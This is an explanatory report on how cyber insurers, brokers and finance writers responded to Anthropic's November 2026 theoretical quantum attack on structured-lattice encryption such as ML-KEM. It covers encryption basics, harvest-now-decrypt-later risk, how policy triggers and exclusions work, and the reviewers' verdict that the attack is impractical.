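# How insurers and the financial sector reacted to Anthropic's lattice cryptography result

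## Background: encryption, stolen data and how a cyber policy works

On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published four papers produced with unreleased versions of its Claude models. One of them, the lattice result, describes a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM, a US encryption standard designed to withstand quantum computers. A lattice is the kind of grid on which ML-KEM's security rests. The attack does not threaten the key sizes in use. Insurers, brokers, exchanges and finance writers reacted within days. The hardest question for insurance, which predates the paper, was who pays when someone steals encrypted data now and reads it years later.

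On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that each had found weaknesses in some of the encryption now in use, but neither named the algorithms. These weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice result, though much of the commentary confused the two. Readers need a little knowledge of encryption to tell them apart, and some knowledge of how a cyber policy works to judge the insurers' reaction.

### Two kinds of encryption

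Symmetric encryption uses a single secret key to lock and unlock a message. It is fast and is the usual way to protect stored data, such as a bank's customer database or a backup. The standard method is AES. The difficulty is getting the same key to two parties who have never met without anyone intercepting it.

Public-key encryption uses a pair of keys, one public and one private. Thomas (2025), in *Lattice-based cryptography*, compares the public key to an open padlock that its owner hands out. Anyone can snap it shut on a box, but only the owner can open it again. To make a digital signature, the owner marks a document with the private key, and anyone can check the mark with the public one.

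A customer who opens a bank's website uses both kinds of encryption. The bank's server presents a certificate, which is a signed statement from a recognised authority that a particular public key belongs to that bank, and the browser checks the signature. The two machines then use public-key methods to agree on a fresh secret key, which AES uses to encrypt the traffic, as Asecuritysite's *So What Is Lattice Encryption?* (2021) explains. Signatures also let a bank check that a payment message is genuine and unaltered. Insurers depend on the same methods for secure websites and remote access and, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Countdown to 'Q-Day' for Cyber Insurers*, to protect the data they send to brokers and to reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers.

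### Why a quantum computer threatens the older methods

RSA, the best-known of the older public-key methods, relies on a calculation that is easy to do but hard to reverse. Anyone can multiply the primes 101 and 103 to get 10,403. Finding the two primes from 10,403 takes longer, and RSA uses primes of around 300 digits. An ordinary computer would need billions of years to factor a large enough number, according to *What Is Post-Quantum Cryptography?*, an explainer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Elliptic-curve methods, which have replaced RSA in many uses because their keys are shorter, rely on a different calculation that is also hard to reverse.

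In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could solve both problems efficiently. Quantum computers calculate with qubits, which can hold a blend of 0 and 1. Shor's method uses this property to find a hidden repeating pattern that reveals the private key. According to NIST's explainer, this could take days or even hours, compared with billions of years on an ordinary computer.

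Nobody has built a quantum computer large enough to break the public-key encryption in common use. NIST mathematician Andrew Regenscheid called existing machines "much too small and unstable" for the task in a July 2026 interview that the agency published as *Quantum Computers May Put Internet Traffic at Risk*. The trade calls the day when a quantum computer can break this encryption Q-Day, and experts' estimates of the wait range from a few years to a few decades.

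Symmetric encryption resists quantum attacks far better than RSA and elliptic-curve methods do. The best-known quantum attack on AES gives the attacker a much smaller advantage, and a longer key restores the security margin. A thief who copies an AES-encrypted backup therefore gains little from a quantum computer, unless the owner has protected the AES key with RSA or an elliptic-curve method. Commentary that describes all encrypted data as open to future decryption tends to omit this distinction.

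### The replacements, and what a lattice is

Post-quantum cryptography consists of encryption and signature methods that run on ordinary computers and are designed to resist attacks by both ordinary and quantum computers. NIST issued its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024. Among them, ML-KEM replaces RSA and elliptic-curve methods for agreeing on a secret key, and ML-DSA replaces them for digital signatures. AES, which is symmetric, remains in use. *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism Standard* (Alagic, Dang and colleagues, 2024) explains that two parties use ML-KEM to set up a shared key over a public channel, then use that key for symmetric encryption.

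Both standards are based on lattices, which are infinite grids of dots. The underlying problem is to find the dot nearest to a point that lies slightly off the grid. This is easy in two dimensions, but in hundreds of dimensions no known method is practical without the private key, which is in effect a description of the grid that makes the nearest dot easy to find.

An unstructured lattice has no regularity beyond being a grid, so describing it takes a lot of data and the keys are large. A structured lattice follows an extra pattern, so it can be described with less data. This makes keys smaller and calculations faster, which is why ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices. The security company ISARA's *Lattice-Based Cryptography* describes the structured versions as "basically the same hard problems" in a more complex setting. But the extra pattern might also give an attacker something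 to exploit, and cryptographers have studied that possibility for years.

According to NIST's explainer, it can take 10 to 20 years after a new encryption algorithm becomes a standard to integrate it fully into information systems. The time needed depends largely on cryptographic agility, the ability to replace one encryption method with another without rebuilding the system. Old banking and insurance systems often lack it, because programmers wrote the encryption method directly into the code.

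### Harvest now, decrypt later

Suppose a 30-year-old woman applies for life insurance in 2026, and her clinic sends the insurer a medical report over a connection that uses elliptic-curve encryption. Someone with access to the network records the traffic, including the opening exchange in which the two machines agreed on an AES key, and keeps the recording even though it is unreadable. If a large enough quantum computer exists in 2040, its owner could break the recorded exchange, recover the key and read the report. The report would still reveal her diagnosis, long after any card number in the same traffic had expired.

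Stealing encrypted data today and storing it until someone can read it is called harvest now, decrypt later. It matters only for information that stays sensitive for a long time, and Regenscheid's examples are health records, financial data, intellectual property and national security information. The practice threatens encrypted data but not digital signatures, because a forger needs the quantum computer at the time of the forgery and recorded signatures contain no secrets to recover. Moving to ML-KEM protects what a company sends from then on, but not traffic that has already been recorded. If anyone ever broke ML-KEM at the sizes in use, they could also read recorded ML-KEM traffic.

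The extent of harvesting is hard to establish because copying traffic in transit can leave no trace on the victim's computers. Insurance Thought Leadership's article says that state-backed groups "are suspected" of it, but a few paragraphs later treats the attacks as already happening. It doesn't describe a case, so the safer reading is that the attacks are suspected.

### What a cyber policy pays for

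Currat, Perry and Yong (2026), in *Cyber insurance unpacked*, give the clearest recent account of the product. Two of them work at the Bank for International Settlements, the central banks' own bank, and Perry works at the international association of insurance supervisors. They divide cover into two parts:

- **First-party cover** pays the policyholder's own losses. These include forensic investigators, letters to affected customers, income lost during an outage, ransom payments and the restoration of data.
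- **Third-party cover** pays for what others demand of the policyholder. Customers may sue over leaked records, card companies may impose penalties, and regulators may levy fines, which the policy pays where the law allows insurance against them.

A single theft of customer data can set off both. Data breaches are the loss that policyholders report most often, though ransomware costs more per case, according to a study of 5,500 claims by the broker Willis, summarised in Insurance Journal's *Doing its Job* (2026). Willis found that insurance adequately covered more than 95% of the average data-breach loss. Currat and colleagues cite an estimate that about 99% of the world's economic losses from cyber incidents are uninsured. Both figures can be right, because Willis counted claims under existing policies and most victims have no policy, or too small a one. As a broker, Willis also has an interest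 in showing that insurance covers losses well.

Neither figure measures the risk from quantum computers. Currat and colleagues set that risk aside in a footnote to concentrate on more immediate threats.

### Which year's policy pays

Cyber policies normally run for a year, but the events of a breach can span several years. Each policy has a trigger, the event that must happen during its year for the policy to apply. For example, a retailer buys a new policy every January. Thieves copy its customer records in March 2024, a director learns of the theft in February 2026, and customers sue in January 2027.

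| Trigger | What has to happen during the policy year | Policy that responds |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | The theft | 2024 |
| Discovery | The policyholder first learns of the theft | 2026 |
| Claims-made | Someone first makes a claim against the policyholder | 2027, if the theft came after the retroactive date |

Occurrence policies suit accidents with an obvious date but work badly for harm that emerges slowly, because the insurers for several different years can end up arguing over the same loss. Insurance Journal (2016) traces the claims-made policy to the industry's wish to end that uncertainty. A claims-made policy covers claims made during its term, even if the incident happened earlier, but not if it happened before the policy's retroactive date. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg points out that the date applies whether or not anyone knew that the earlier act could lead to a claim.

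Cyber policies commonly use different triggers for third-party and first-party cover. In the January 2026 specimen wording from the insurer Tokio Marine HCC (2026), third-party cover is claims-made with a retroactive date, while first-party cover depends on discovery by a senior executive. Chubb's sample wording for small businesses makes the same split, and the policy that Coalition (2026) issued to the town council of Barton upon Humber in England broadly does too.

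Other policies have stricter wording. Hiscox's *Cyber Coverage Part* (2019), a US specimen, requires a breach to occur on or after the retroactive date and to be discovered during the policy period, and it applies this to the policyholder's own costs as well as to lawsuits. If a theft in 2020 were discovered in 2026, under a policy with a retroactive date of January 2022, Tokio Marine HCC's discovery clause could still pay for the investigation and the letters to customers, while Hiscox's wording would pay nothing.

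A policyholder can sometimes fix the policy year of a future claim by giving notice of circumstances, which means telling the insurer about something likely to lead to a claim. If the retailer did this in 2026, the 2027 lawsuit would count as a 2026 claim. The notice has to be specific. Tokio Marine HCC asks for the event, the nature of the possible claim, and how and when the policyholder became aware of it. Hiscox also asks for the likely claimants, as far as the policyholder can identify them. A general fear of future trouble would probably not meet either standard. Some policies group related losses into one year without any notice. Under a standard US form that PropertyCasualty360 (2021) analyses, losses that share the same facts belong to the policy year in which the first of them was discovered.

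A policyholder's prior knowledge can also rule out cover. Tokio Marine HCC excludes matters that could reasonably have led to a claim if an executive knew of them, or reasonably should have, before a date fixed in the policy. Late notice can also forfeit cover. Harvard University lost its cover under a claims-made policy from Zurich this way, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance reference works. A US appeals court held in August 2023 that failure to give timely written notice under such a policy is not excused just because the insurer suffered no harm.

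A company that stops buying cover can pay for an extended reporting period, during which the old policy still covers new claims over earlier acts. Tokio Marine HCC offers a maximum of 36 months, for up to twice the annual premium. The wait for Q-Day could be much longer than three years, and from 4 December the insurance trade was asking which policy, if any, would pay for data decrypted long after it was stolen.

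### Exclusions, silent cover and accumulation

Exclusions remove particular causes or costs from cover. Currat and colleagues list common ones, including war, hostile acts by states, physical damage and failures of infrastructure such as the electricity grid. The scope of an exclusion depends on its wording. Tokio Marine HCC, for example, excludes a state's cyber operation when it forms part of a war or does major harm to a country's essential services, security or defence. State espionage against a single company would not ordinarily reach that threshold. Hiscox's specimen policy excludes most costs of repairing, upgrading or replacing systems, so a company that replaces its old encryption would probably have to pay for the work.

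A policy gives affirmative cover when it names a risk as insured, and silent cover when it neither includes nor excludes the risk explicitly. Insurers learned how much silent cover could cost them from NotPetya, malicious software that spread around the world in 2017. Currat and colleagues report that about 85% of the insured losses fell under property policies that did not mention cyberattacks, and some property insurers had to pay for a risk they had never priced. Lloyd's of London, the specialist insurance market, has since required its insurers to state in every policy whether it covers cyber risks. The problem has shrunk, but in a 2022 stress test by the UK regulator, silent cover still accounted for around 7% of gross losses in each scenario.

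Insurers worry most about accumulation, the build-up of losses when one cause hits many policyholders at once. Fire insurance works because a fire in Leeds does not start one in Lyon. But firms in both cities may use the same cloud provider or software, and a single fault can produce claims from both on the same day, under several kinds of policy. Insurers respond by capping payouts, excluding some risks and simulating bad scenarios, controls that Currat and colleagues call "imperfect". In *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance*, a report for the insurers' own research association, Pain and Romanosky (2026) concede that some cyber risks are uninsurable because the possible losses are too large or too uncertain.

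## April to mid-November 2026: what insurers thought of quantum risk before the announcement

For most of 2026, insurers treated AI and quantum computers as separate worries, and the one about AI became urgent first. They expected AI to find software flaws faster than companies could repair them, and quantum computers to break the older kinds of encryption at some later date.

### The spring debate over Mythos

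In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws with little human help. In testing it found thousands of such flaws, some unnoticed for decades, in the major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access, under the name Project Glasswing, so they could repair their systems before anyone else had such a tool. Finance ministers and central bankers held urgent talks about the model at the International Monetary Fund's meetings in Washington, according to Healy, McCoy and Hopkins (2026) in *Claude Mythos, silent AI and the insurance industry's next inflection point*, an article for the law firm DAC Beachcroft. On 9 June Anthropic released a more heavily secured version as Claude Fable 5, the trade magazine Carrier Management reported.

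Insurers cared mainly about time. *The AI Boom* (2026), a viewpoint article in Insurance Journal, argued that insurability depends on time as much as on probability. The gap between the discovery of a flaw and the first loss lets companies fix the flaw and lets insurers price the remaining risk. In *Will Claude Mythos impact the coverage and cost of cyber insurance?* (2026), a briefing for Airmic, the UK association of risk managers, two brokers from WTW, the group that owns Willis, reported that this gap averaged 771 days in 2018 and had fallen to hours in some cases by 2024. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is an average and the second describes a few extreme cases, but the downward trend is clear enough.

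Executives who spoke to the trade press were worried but fairly confident. Simon Hughes of the cyber insurance provider Cowbell told Snape, in *Can cyber insurance survive the Mythos shock?*, that insurers could respond to AI-powered attacks once they spotted the patterns. He was more concerned that Mythos could find more flaws than anyone could defend against. Alessandro Lezzi of the insurer Beazley said such models were still expensive to run, which kept most criminals from using them. Beazley had also bought more than $1 billion of protection against a single cyber event hitting many of its customers.

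Jeff Kulikowski of Westfield Specialty compared Mythos with the surge in ransomware of 2016 and 2017, when extortion went from almost nothing to roughly 80% of cyber claims. He said insurers had "a year of pain" because they had not priced for it, and then they adjusted. They could adjust because ransomware victims claim quickly, so insurers soon had losses to learn from. Data that a thief stores for ten years doesn't produce such early claims.

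Policy terms had barely changed by June. The WTW brokers explained that cyber policies generally apply whatever tools an attacker used, and they found no evidence that Mythos had changed prices or policy structure. But they expected companies with weak controls to face harder questions at renewal, especially about how fast they install security updates. They also noted that some clauses might now matter more. Some policies limit or exclude payment when an attacker used a known flaw that the company had left open, or when the company took unreasonably long to install an update. Others require a reasonable standard of security.

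Those clauses suit software flaws, which a supplier can usually repair, better than they suit encryption. Nobody can patch RSA against a quantum computer, but an insurer might one day argue that a company that ignored the replacement standards for years lacked reasonable security.

The lawyers at DAC Beachcroft were more concerned than the brokers. They wrote that most cyber policies did not mention AI at all, and called this "silent AI", after the silent cyber cover that had caught out property insurers. They expected disputes over whether AI "caused" a loss if it found the flaw that a criminal then used. They also saw a growing number of AI exclusions, but a month later the WTW brokers found no clear evidence that insurers were seeking any. The difference may be because the brokers were writing about cyber policies and the lawyers partly about insurance in general. Hughes opposed AI exclusions,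 and Beazley was moving towards wording that addressed AI explicitly.

Cyber cover was getting cheaper while this debate took place. US rates fell in the first quarter of 2026 for the eighth quarter in a row, according to state regulators' figures reported in *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026). Claims had risen 20% in 2025, and the share of premiums that insurers paid out on losses had risen from 48.7% to 53%. The quarter ended before Anthropic announced Mythos, so the figures can't show how insurers reacted to it. But they show that competition was pushing prices down while losses grew, which made it an awkward time to start charging for a risk that might be ten years away.

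### Cowbell puts quantum computing in the policy

Quantum computing was already a minor topic among insurers. In March the insurer AXA XL said the industry and its clients had about ten years to prepare, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Cyber insurers and clients have decade to prepare* (2026). On 6 April the Professional Liability Underwriting Society (PLUS), a US trade body, published a more pessimistic article, *Quantum Risk* (2026), by two consultants, Jessica Centeno and Brandon Welch. They warned that if quantum computers broke widely used encryption, the losses would be "global and simultaneous", and claims might arrive years after the original theft. Many policies also left unclear whether quantum decryption counted as a security failure or even a warlike event, and Centeno and Welch expected that ambiguity to lead to litigation.

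Centeno and Welch thought claims could also arise under directors' and officers' insurance, which covers company leaders when investors or others sue them. Shareholders might allege that a board had ignored official warnings, spent too little on new encryption or misdescribed the company's readiness. A buyer could also inherit the problem by acquiring a company whose encrypted data thieves had already copied. Centeno and Welch both work for firms that sell services to cyber insurers and their clients, so they had a commercial reason to raise the alarm, but the gaps they described in policy wording were real.

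Two weeks later, on 21 April, Cowbell (2026) addressed the ambiguity by launching Prime One, a policy for companies in the United States with annual revenues between $250 million and $1 billion. It had limits of up to $10 million and gave affirmative cover for AI incidents and quantum computing risks. Cowbell said the quantum part covers "potential encryption vulnerabilities and the compromise of encrypted data as quantum capabilities evolve". The product page lists this cover in the base form, so customers do not have to buy it as an extra. The insurer Chaucer carries the risk on a non-admitted basis, outside the ordinary state licensing system, which gives it more freedom over wording and price.

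A week earlier, Cowbell had observed in *Looking Ahead* (2026) that most cyber policies assume a short interval between an incident and its effects, and that "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks break that assumption. It followed up in May with *Quantum Computing Incident Coverage* (2026), which promised that policyholders would not fall into a gap of "silent or ambiguous policy language".

Cowbell's overview for brokers, *Prime One*, describes the quantum cover in one sentence. It doesn't define a quantum computing incident or specify whether the theft or the decryption has to fall within the policy year, and it adds that only the issued policy determines what Chaucer will pay. An older Cowbell form for smaller companies, *Cyber Risk Insurance Policy* (2021), covers lawsuits on a claims-made basis with a retroactive date. If Prime One does the same, a customer whose policy names quantum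 decryption could still get nothing because the thief copied the data before that date.

The cover was also cheap to offer in 2026, because no existing quantum computer could cause the loss and a one-year policy lets the insurer reconsider before each renewal. Cowbell was not the first to offer it. Wells (2025) reports in *Google Cloud expands Risk Protection Program across EMEA* that Google Cloud's insurance programme for its customers already included cover for quantum-enabled attacks in May 2025. Munich Re was a founding partner, and Beazley and Chubb joined that month. Chubb advertises its version as affirmative cover for a "quantum exploit".

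In June the trade site Cyber Insurance News warned of a timing problem. Most cyber cover is claims-made, so data stolen in 2026 and decrypted in 2032 could fall outside the policy then in force (later summarized in Hinton, 2026, *IBM's Quantum Safety Lead Doesn't Expect A Cyber Catastrophe*). A company that renewed every year and kept a retroactive date before 2026 might still have cover for a lawsuit in 2032, but one that switched insurers and accepted a later date probably would not.

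### The deadlines move closer

Over the summer insurers began to talk about dates for quantum risk. A specialist quoted by Airmic in June told risk managers to treat quantum computing as a material risk from 2030 to 2035 onwards. On 22 June President Trump signed an order to speed up the US government's move to post-quantum cryptography (summarised in the law firm Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Two Executive Orders on Quantum Computing*, 2026). Federal agencies must use the new methods in their most important systems for agreeing on keys by the end of 2030, and for digital signatures by the end of 2031. According to Snape's *Forget AI* (2026), the order also directs regulators to propose rules that would hold many federal contractors to the 2030 date. Those rules would extend the deadline to private companies that buy cyber insurance.

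Official estimates of when Q-Day would arrive were less precise. Snape cited a US Government Accountability Office report that experts thought a quantum computer that could break encryption was roughly 10 to 20 years away. She advised insurers to spend less effort on guessing the date and more on finding where old systems and long-lived data could produce concentrated losses.

The Lloyd's insurer Brit thought the quantum threat to encryption was closer than previously expected. In *Decrypting the Quantum Risk*, published after the June order, it said the market had been working to a date around 2035 but had since brought it forward by a couple of years. Its main evidence was that Google and the internet company Cloudflare had each set a 2029 deadline for moving their own systems to quantum-resistant encryption. Brit added that Google's deadline did not mean encryption would fail that year.

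Brit asked brokers to imagine a client calling in 2029 because criminals had decrypted files stolen in 2020 and were publishing them. Recorded network traffic would be a better example, because stored files usually have symmetric encryption, the kind that quantum computers threaten least.

### Buselli's keynote

The fullest public discussion of quantum risk for an insurance audience took place in the last week of October, at the Zywave Cyber Risk Conference in New York. John Buselli, who has worked on quantum safety at IBM Research for a decade, gave a keynote called "Prepare, Not Panic". Jacqueline Goralczyk, chief compliance officer of the nanotechnology company NY CREATES, asked the questions. IBM builds quantum computers and also sells products and services to protect against them, so it stands to gain when companies upgrade.

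Goralczyk asked whether the change to post-quantum cryptography could become what insurers call a cat event, a catastrophe that causes losses across many policyholders at once. "I don't think so," Buselli replied, after warning that the future is hard to predict. He trusted governments and international advisory bodies to keep the transition moving, and thought that companies that lagged behind might be attacked individually. The PLUS article had instead predicted simultaneous losses around the world. Much depends on whether companies replace their old encryption before many attackers can break it. Buselli expected wider access to code-breaking machines perhaps in the later 2030s, and Brit noted that UK guidance tells organisations to retire vulnerable encryption by 2035. If both dates held, most of the vulnerable encryption would be gone by then. Neither date is certain, and Buselli's reassurance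 depended on companies replacing their encryption, which IBM sells them the means to do.

Buselli did not rule out a catastrophe. If one came, he expected it to spread through the supply chain, among companies that trade with one another, and he worried most about the payment network. He mentioned ACH, which US banks use to process transfers such as wages and bills in batches. Banks have to settle what they owe each other every day. Buselli said an attacker could disrupt that settlement without altering many payment records, and could do serious damage quickly if nobody noticed.

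Buselli saw danger in the upgrade itself, because trading partners have to change their encryption together. If a bank switches to a new method and its payroll processor does not, the connection might fail, or the two systems might fall back on the old method without anyone realising. He said companies don't yet coordinate such changes very well. This is a difficulty for insurers because a policyholder's safety would depend on the progress of partners that the insurer may know nothing about.

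Buselli thought the first quantum attacks would be secret. He expected only a few players to have a code-breaking machine at first, chiefly China and the United States. During the Second World War, the Allies broke the German Enigma cipher but let some attacks go ahead, because acting on everything they knew would have prompted Germany to change its codes. The owner of a quantum computer would have the same reason for restraint. Buselli thought the early uses might be political, such as learning an opponent's position before a negotiation, with economic disruption coming later. This order explains how he could expect secrecy and still worry about payments, since a state trying to hide its ability would be unlikely to start by disrupting bank settlement.

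Brit's underwriting consultant, Tim Hodgkins, reached a similar view. He expected governments, defence contractors and drug companies to be the first targets, but thought the technology would eventually leak to other attackers through proxies. If he and Buselli are right, insurers may see few claims from the early attacks, since most victims won't know that anyone has read their data. A lack of claims would then be poor evidence that the risk was small.

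Buselli also considered fewer kinds of data to be at risk than much of the trade did. He saw no practical quantum threat to stored data under symmetric encryption for the next 20 or 30 years, and he doubted that anyone would mount an expensive attack on records that lose their value within ten. He worried more about digital signatures. If an attacker could forge them, people could no longer be sure who had signed a document, and he gave the example of an insurance policy whose beneficiaries were in doubt. Software updates and the AI agents that companies let into their systems also depend on signatures.

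He also said that nobody had shown him how to price the risk, Hinton reported, although he had specialized in the field for ten years. Pricing is hard because insurers have no past quantum losses to work from and no agreed date for Q-Day. Buselli also pointed out that a company may know when a thief took its data but not when the thief decrypted it. Cowbell and Chubb had nonetheless underwritten the risk. Low limits and annual renewal can contain it, but an insurer still needs a way to work out what to charge.

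### New encryption as the cure

These commentators disagreed about dates and the chance of a catastrophe, but they agreed that the danger lay in RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography and that the remedy was to replace them. Airmic told its members that post-quantum cryptography "is secure against both the classical system and the quantum system". Insurance Thought Leadership advised companies to protect their most critical data with the new algorithms first, and urged insurers to check their clients' plans for doing so. AXA XL and the technology company Thales told organisations to prepare for post-quantum cryptography, according to Insurance Business' *AXA XL and Thales warn cyber risk is becoming harder to price*. A PLUS article even suggested that moving to it slowly might count as negligence.

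This advice was sensible and followed official policy. It also gave insurers something to check, since a company that had moved to post-quantum encryption looked safer than one that had not. Few companies had gone far. *One In Five Companies Look Quantum-Ready From Outside* (Hinton, 2026) reported signs of post-quantum encryption at about 21% of the companies that the ratings firm Black Kite monitors.

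There was little discussion of the chance that someone might find a weakness in the replacements, perhaps with help from an AI model. Airmic called them "secure", whereas a cryptographer would more likely have said that nobody had yet found a practical attack. Cowbell came closest to allowing for a flaw, perhaps without intending to. Its description of the quantum cover refers to encryption in general rather than just the older methods, and its May article recommended cryptographic agility, which would help a company replace ML-KEM as much as RSA.

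## 30 November: the lattice papers and the first insurance headline

On 16 November Anthropic sent drafts of its lattice papers to the US government and to some independent cryptographers. Several of the cryptographers belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry that reviews discoveries affecting encryption. In the two weeks before Anthropic published the papers, a rumour spread that an AI company had broken RSA. It was still circulating on the day the insurance press first covered the real result.

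### Two weeks of rumour

The rumour predated the drafts. According to America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026), a web page that followed the story day by day, it began in October as speculation about the AI companies' new results in mathematics and spread through anonymous posts in November. Some people also claimed that someone had proved P=NP, which would mean that many problems now too hard for computers, including those behind encryption, can be solved quickly.

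The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made the rumour somewhat more credible on 25 November, when he wrote that he trusted what he had heard, although he had not seen the work. Two days later he added that the breakthrough he had specific information about "will not lead to imminent danger for any currently deployed cryptosystems". America 2.0 rated the evidence for a break of RSA as "low", the bottom of its four grades, because nobody had published a method or broken a real key.

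On Saturday 28 November the Guardian reported that leading AI companies were withholding important findings about cryptography. Elon Musk wrote that he had heard "from a few people" that an AI lab might have cracked RSA-2048, a widely used version of RSA. Tangermann (2026), in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*, reported that an Anthropic engineer had shared a link to a then-unpublished CIRG statement, which set off more speculation. CIRG's launch added to the speculation, although Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, wrote on Sunday that no public evidence confirmed a practical break.

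On Monday morning Germany's federal cybersecurity agency said its experts were "intensively reviewing claims" that someone had broken RSA-2048. It did not say the claims were true, but Tangermann's headline presented the statement as a warning that RSA "May Have Been Cracked".

People had some reason to fear the worst. Less than two weeks earlier, researchers using AI had found a critical flaw in Java, a programming language used in much business software, and the rush to repair it had caused widespread outages. But better information about the encryption story was also available by Monday. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi had posted that he had seen a "very significant" result and that it did not concern RSA. Reuters reported that Anthropic planned an announcement about post-quantum encryption. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Preparing Announcement About Its Encryption Discovery*, relayed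 a Wired report that the subject was probably lattices.

The difference mattered to banks and their insurers. If someone could break RSA with an ordinary computer, many bank websites and signed payment messages would be at risk at once. A quantum attack on ML-KEM needs a machine that nobody has built, and many financial firms had not yet adopted ML-KEM. In *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, an article for the cybersecurity news site The Record, Martin (2026) called the social media claims about RSA false.

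### What Anthropic published

The four papers appeared late on Monday. Three support the security of lattice-based encryption, chiefly the kind that uses unstructured lattices. The fourth contains the lattice result. Anthropic also published versions of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical reasoning.

According to the lattice result, a quantum computer can solve certain problems on structured lattices more easily than the same problems on unstructured lattices of similar size, provided the structured ones are large enough. ML-KEM and ML-DSA both use structured lattices. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits, that FN-DSA, another signature method NIST has selected, also uses them. Before this result, the most practical attacks ignored the extra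 pattern in structured lattices.

The condition about size determines how much the result matters in practice. As an invented example, suppose one method takes 2ⁿ steps to solve a problem of size n, and a rival takes ten million times n. At size 10, the first method needs 1,024 steps and the rival needs 100 million. At size 40, the first needs about 1.1 trillion steps and the rival needs 400 million. Anthropic's attack follows the same general pattern. It is faster than the known methods only on lattices far larger than anyone uses, and it is much slower at the sizes used in practice.

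CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the rate at which the attacker's work grows. A structured lattice consists of repeating blocks. If the number of blocks stays the same and the block size n increases, the work grows roughly like n raised to a power that itself rises with the logarithm of n. This quasi-polynomial growth is far slower than cryptographers had believed, but the formula leaves out constants that outweigh the attacker's advantage at practical sizes.

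The attack gains its advantage as blocks get larger, but ML-KEM's designers fixed the block size at 256, and its more secure versions use more blocks. Nobody can therefore use the paper's growth rate to predict a date or a key size at which ML-KEM would fail.

Anthropic tried and failed to turn the result into a practical threat to widely deployed systems. It said the findings "do not have practical, real-world consequences for today's security systems". Its failure is useful evidence against such a threat, since few organisations have stronger tools, but the evidence covers only what Anthropic tried before the end of November.

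Anthropic also found no better way to attack mainstream lattice systems with an ordinary computer, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. CIRG regarded this as meaningful evidence that mainstream systems built on unstructured lattices can withstand quantum computers. Anthropic said it was somewhat less confident over the long run in the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which use structured lattices, but still ranked them among "the strongest public key algorithms available".

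CIRG distinguished Anthropic's quantum attack from OpenAI's October refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard some logic problems are. Other researchers used the refutation to find slightly faster attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers, but Anthropic's attack does not depend on that work.

### What the attack would cost

CIRG called the scale of the attack "galactic", a word computer scientists use for methods that are fast in theory but need too much computation ever to run. With help from AI models, the group optimised the attack and estimated that running it against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, even on assumptions that favoured the attacker.

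The number 2¹⁰⁰⁰ has 302 digits. Trying every possible key for the 128-bit version of AES, which is already infeasible, would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, a number with 39 digits. Martin pointed out that the attack would take more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe, even if every atom contained a universe of its own. An MIT cryptographer said the attack would need quantum computers "larger than the Earth", according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026).

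These figures describe the attack as it stood on 30 November. CIRG thought it reasonable to expect improvements in the near future, but left open whether they would reduce the computation needed to break the real standards. Ordinary tuning would not make the attack practical, because even a trillionfold speedup would remove only about 12 digits from a number with more than 302 digits. A practical threat would require a new idea that changed how the required computation grows, and nobody can reliably estimate how likely that is.

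### What the reviewers advised

CIRG recommended that organisations continue moving to post-quantum cryptography. It reasoned that a quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve methods with far fewer resources than the new attack needs, so a company that delayed the move over worries about ML-KEM would be keeping the weaker protection. The group advised companies to choose the highest security level each application can support and to build in cryptographic agility. It also urged NIST to standardise more methods based on different mathematics, even if they are less efficient. NIST has already picked one such method, HQC, as a backup.

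CIRG also encouraged the use of hybrids, which combine two methods so that an attacker has to break both. Hybrids are already common. Martin reported that about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare uses ML-KEM, typically paired with an older algorithm. That pairing protects the traffic if someone finds a way to break ML-KEM with an ordinary computer. It would help little against a quantum attack on ML-KEM, because a quantum computer able to run one could presumably break the older algorithm too. Protecting against such an attack would require combining two post-quantum methods based on different mathematics.

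Ryan's advice to companies already using ML-KEM was "Right now, do nothing." He thought a company was more likely to expose its data by changing keys in a hurry and making a mistake than by leaving ML-KEM in place. But he thought experts should reassess the strength of the standards, which he expected to take weeks or months. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre repeated its recommendation to plan and carry out the move to post-quantum cryptography.

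On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident in the security of our post-quantum cryptography standards". It asked organisations to speed up their planned move, starting with high-risk and critical systems, and said cryptographers urgently needed to re-evaluate their projections because AI tools were improving so quickly. NIST chose these standards and has an interest in defending them, but CIRG had already reached much the same view of the immediate risk. NIST's call for speed followed a separate advisory from the National Security Agency, so it is not a sign that the lattice result had alarmed NIST.

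### "Reportedly breaks"

The trade news site Insurance Business published its article on the same day as the papers. Owens (2026) promised "new questions for cyber insurers" in the headline, which began *Anthropic reportedly breaks heavy duty encryption standard*. According to the summary underneath, Anthropic "is said to have found a way to crack" ML-KEM, whose users include Amazon, the National Security Agency and the messaging app Signal.

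Owens named the right standard, which many people had failed to do over the weekend, but was wrong to call it broken. Cryptographers can call a method broken if an attack is somewhat faster than the designers intended, even if the attack needs more computation than anyone could carry out. Martin noted that ML-KEM and ML-DSA remained unbroken even by that strict test, since the new attack is slower than the old ones at the sizes in use. Adding "reportedly" does not correct the headline, because it marks the claim as second-hand but doesn't indicate that the attack fails against the real standard.

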